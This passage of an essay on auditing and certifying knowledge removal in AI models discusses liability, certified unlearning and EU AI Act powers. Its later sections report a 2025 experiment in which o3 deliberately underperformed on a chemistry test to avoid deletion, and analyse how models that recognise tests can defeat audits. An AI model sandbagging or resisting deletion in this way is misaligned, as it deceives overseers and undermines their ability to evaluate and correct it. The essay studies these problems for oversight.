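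Withdrawing a certificate works best for a closed service, where the provider can replace the model for all its customers at once. Carmakers have to fix recalled cars one by one, but they can find most of them. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a model should have to pass a relearning test before its provider publishes the weights.

Withdrawal also comes too late for anyone who has already relied on the certificate. If Anna Berg dropped her complaint because of the certificate, she should be able to file it again.

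### Liability without proof of intention

American emissions law does not require proof of intent to cheat, as the General Motors case showed. Ferrara lists strict liability, which does not depend on fault, among the parts of emissions enforcement that AI regulators could adopt, but only for devices that someone engineered. He leaves open how the law should treat devices that emerge in training.

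One practical reason to cover both is that an auditor can rarely prove what a provider intended. Another is that the provider is in the best position to test other forms of question before applying for a certificate.

The objection is that this would punish honest failures to generalise. How much that matters depends on the penalty. In the earlier example, a certificate was worth $10 million, real removal cost $4 million and a provider that was caught cheating lost $50 million. Let *q* be the probability that an honest removal later turns out to have failed. If honest failures cost as much as fraud, an honest application is worth

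10 − 4 − 50*q*

million dollars. This is negative once *q* exceeds 12%, and the research on format-dependent forgetting gives little reason to expect a failure rate that low. Careful providers would stop applying. If an honest failure cost $10 million instead, applying would remain worthwhile up to a *q* of 60%.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines only for providers that acted intentionally or negligently, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence is easier to prove than an intention to deceive, and what counts as negligent can change as knowledge improves. A provider that tested only one form of question in 2024 could plausibly plead ignorance, but since then several groups have published experiments in which forgetting did not carry over to other forms of question.

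It is probably fairest to decide separately whether the certificate lapses and whether the provider is fined. A certificate that turns out to be wrong should lapse no matter who is to blame, because the people relying on it are equally misled. Fines should depend on whether the provider was careless or left something off its list. An honest provider would then lose the certificate and the money it spent on the failed removal, but would not be penalized as if it had committed fraud.

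### Certificates based on process or proof

A certificate could instead rest on how the provider made the model. If the provider retrains it from scratch without the forget set, the result is a reference model by definition and has no knowledge from that set to conceal.

The auditor would still have to rule out falsified training records and check that the training data excluded everything it should have. The second check is close to impossible for virology but manageable for a single novel, although quotations and summaries of the novel may remain elsewhere in the data.

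*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that makes the further training and serving of models auditable. It argues that behavioural tests cannot show whether a company carried out the agreed training or is running the agreed version. It also describes VTUNE, which plants hidden triggers in the training data and afterwards checks whether the model reacts to them, but this catches only a company that skipped the training entirely.

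Even a perfect record of the removal process proves that the knowledge is gone only if the method was retraining. A signed log showing that a provider ran NPO on the forget set, for example, doesn't rule out any of the failures that researchers have found in models treated with NPO.

#### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Certified approximate unlearning aims to give a comparable assurance without retraining from scratch. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that for neural networks the usual method is to continue training on the retain set while adding random noise. The noise obscures whatever trace the forget set left in the weights. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the model worse.

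The guarantee limits how much more likely any outcome is after the removal procedure than after retraining: at most e^ε times as likely, plus δ. It also covers anything that an auditor calculates from the finished model. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, and that a relearning test raises a false alarm for 5% of retrained models. It can then raise an alarm for at most

e^0.1 × 5% + 0.1% ≈ 5.6%

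of the models that come out of the removal procedure. The same limit applies to a quiz, a conversation or a question in Hindi. If anyone could achieve such values for a large language model, format-dependent forgetting would be no more common than in retrained models. The auditor would still have to confirm that the provider ran the procedure with the right amount of noise, and the guarantee would not cover filters or a second model elsewhere in the service.

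The percentages describe many possible runs of each procedure, but an auditor has one particular model. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, January 2026) showed why this matters by making very small changes to pictures that image classifiers were meant to forget. A classifier altered to forget the pictures sometimes still recognised a changed picture when one retrained without them did not. The paper calls this residual knowledge and found it for more than 7% of the forgotten pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

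They also prove that the guarantee can't exclude this. With a probability of 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), the limit for deliberately changed pictures weakens from a factor of e^ε to at least e^2ε. This probability is about 2% for the values above. A second proof shows that for pictures with many pixels, the two models disagree on a given picture or a close variant of it with a probability not far below that. This proof assumes that the models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, most of which would look like noise, so it is weaker than the word "inevitable" in its title suggests.

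Two models retrained with different random numbers would also disagree on some pictures, so disagreement alone is not evidence of remaining knowledge. There is evidence if the altered model recognises more of the changed pictures than retrained models usually do, which an auditor could measure with several retrained models. Hsu and colleagues also reduced the problem with extra training that penalises the model for recognising changed versions of the forgotten pictures.

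The result resembles a failure of robust cleanness because the model behaves correctly on the original inputs but not on very similar ones. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a very similar input may be a rephrased question, but these experiments did not test that.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much removed knowledge small changes to the weights can restore, and extend it to models that have undergone certified unlearning. Their result is the closest mathematical counterpart to a relearning test. But Hsu and colleagues note that the main certification frameworks rely on assumptions about training that may not hold for complex models.

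### What current law provides

No known law provides for certificates of knowledge removal, but the EU has some of the powers that such a scheme would need. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, either to check compliance when other information is insufficient or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts.

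Access under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) can include the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is answering. An investigator with this access could retrain a model, read its internal signals and compare the tested copy with the one in service. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. The provider would still know about the evaluation, so the investigator would also need ordinary accounts.

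The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules become enforceable only in 2027 for models already on the market when the code appeared, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information. These powers would fit a false claim about hazardous knowledge, since biological and chemical weapons are among the risks that companies must assess under the EU code. Anna Berg would have to take her complaint to a data protection regulator instead.

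The code covers models that behave differently in tests. Its definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Companies must use the best available methods to minimise this risk, including further training. They must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. They may not store or analyse outside evaluators' tests without permission. Test results must be a reliable guide to behaviour outside the test, which is close to what Ferrara calls the intended criterion.

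The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that have signed. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Ferrara wrote in June 2026 that neither the AI Act nor the main American frameworks require auditors to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. The July regulation makes this comparison possible but does not require it.

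In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that CAISI and other outside evaluators lack the time and access to test them rigorously, and urges Congress to consider rules on access. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones. Neither body is known to have the legal power to demand a company's model weights.

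### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Emissions regulators measure a physical quantity, such as the mass of NOx a car emits per kilometre, and two laboratories with good instruments will get similar results. Knowledge has no such unit, so a score depends on which facts the auditor chose, how she asked about them and how hard she tried to draw out the answers. Her task is easier in one respect, because all copies of a model's weights are identical, while cars vary from the start and wear out differently.

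There is also no agreed limit for knowledge removal. When Volkswagen's fraud became public, the standards for its cars allowed 43.5 mg of NOx per kilometre in the United States and 180 mg in the EU. The fourfold difference shows that regulators had some choice in setting the limit, but both limits were published and binding. For knowledge removal, the natural limit is the score of a reference model, but such a model usually doesn't exist for hazardous knowledge. Regulators could still choose a number, as they did for NOx, once they agreed on the test.

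Training a model to see what it remembers can teach it something new, whereas measuring a car's exhaust doesn't make the engine dirtier. If the test restores the hazardous knowledge, the auditor has to secure or destroy the retrained copy.

The biggest difference is that Volkswagen's software did only what engineers had programmed it to do, while a model may recognise the test on its own. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers to a chemistry test and then submitted a failing score, after reading a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted, even though nobody had told it to avoid deletion.

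Kovařík and colleagues calculate how this affects the value of testing. Suppose there is an even chance that a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, both in tests and in use. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is such a model fall from 1:1 to less than 1:20,000. But if a model that misbehaves in use can recognize tests and behave well in all of them, it passes just as a well-behaved model would, so the odds stay at 1:1 however many tests the auditor runs.

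Rules for providers have limited force against such a model. An honest company could hand over the right weights, complete its list truthfully and not know that the model was withholding anything. Liability would give the company a reason to check, but it would have to use the same imperfect methods as the auditor.
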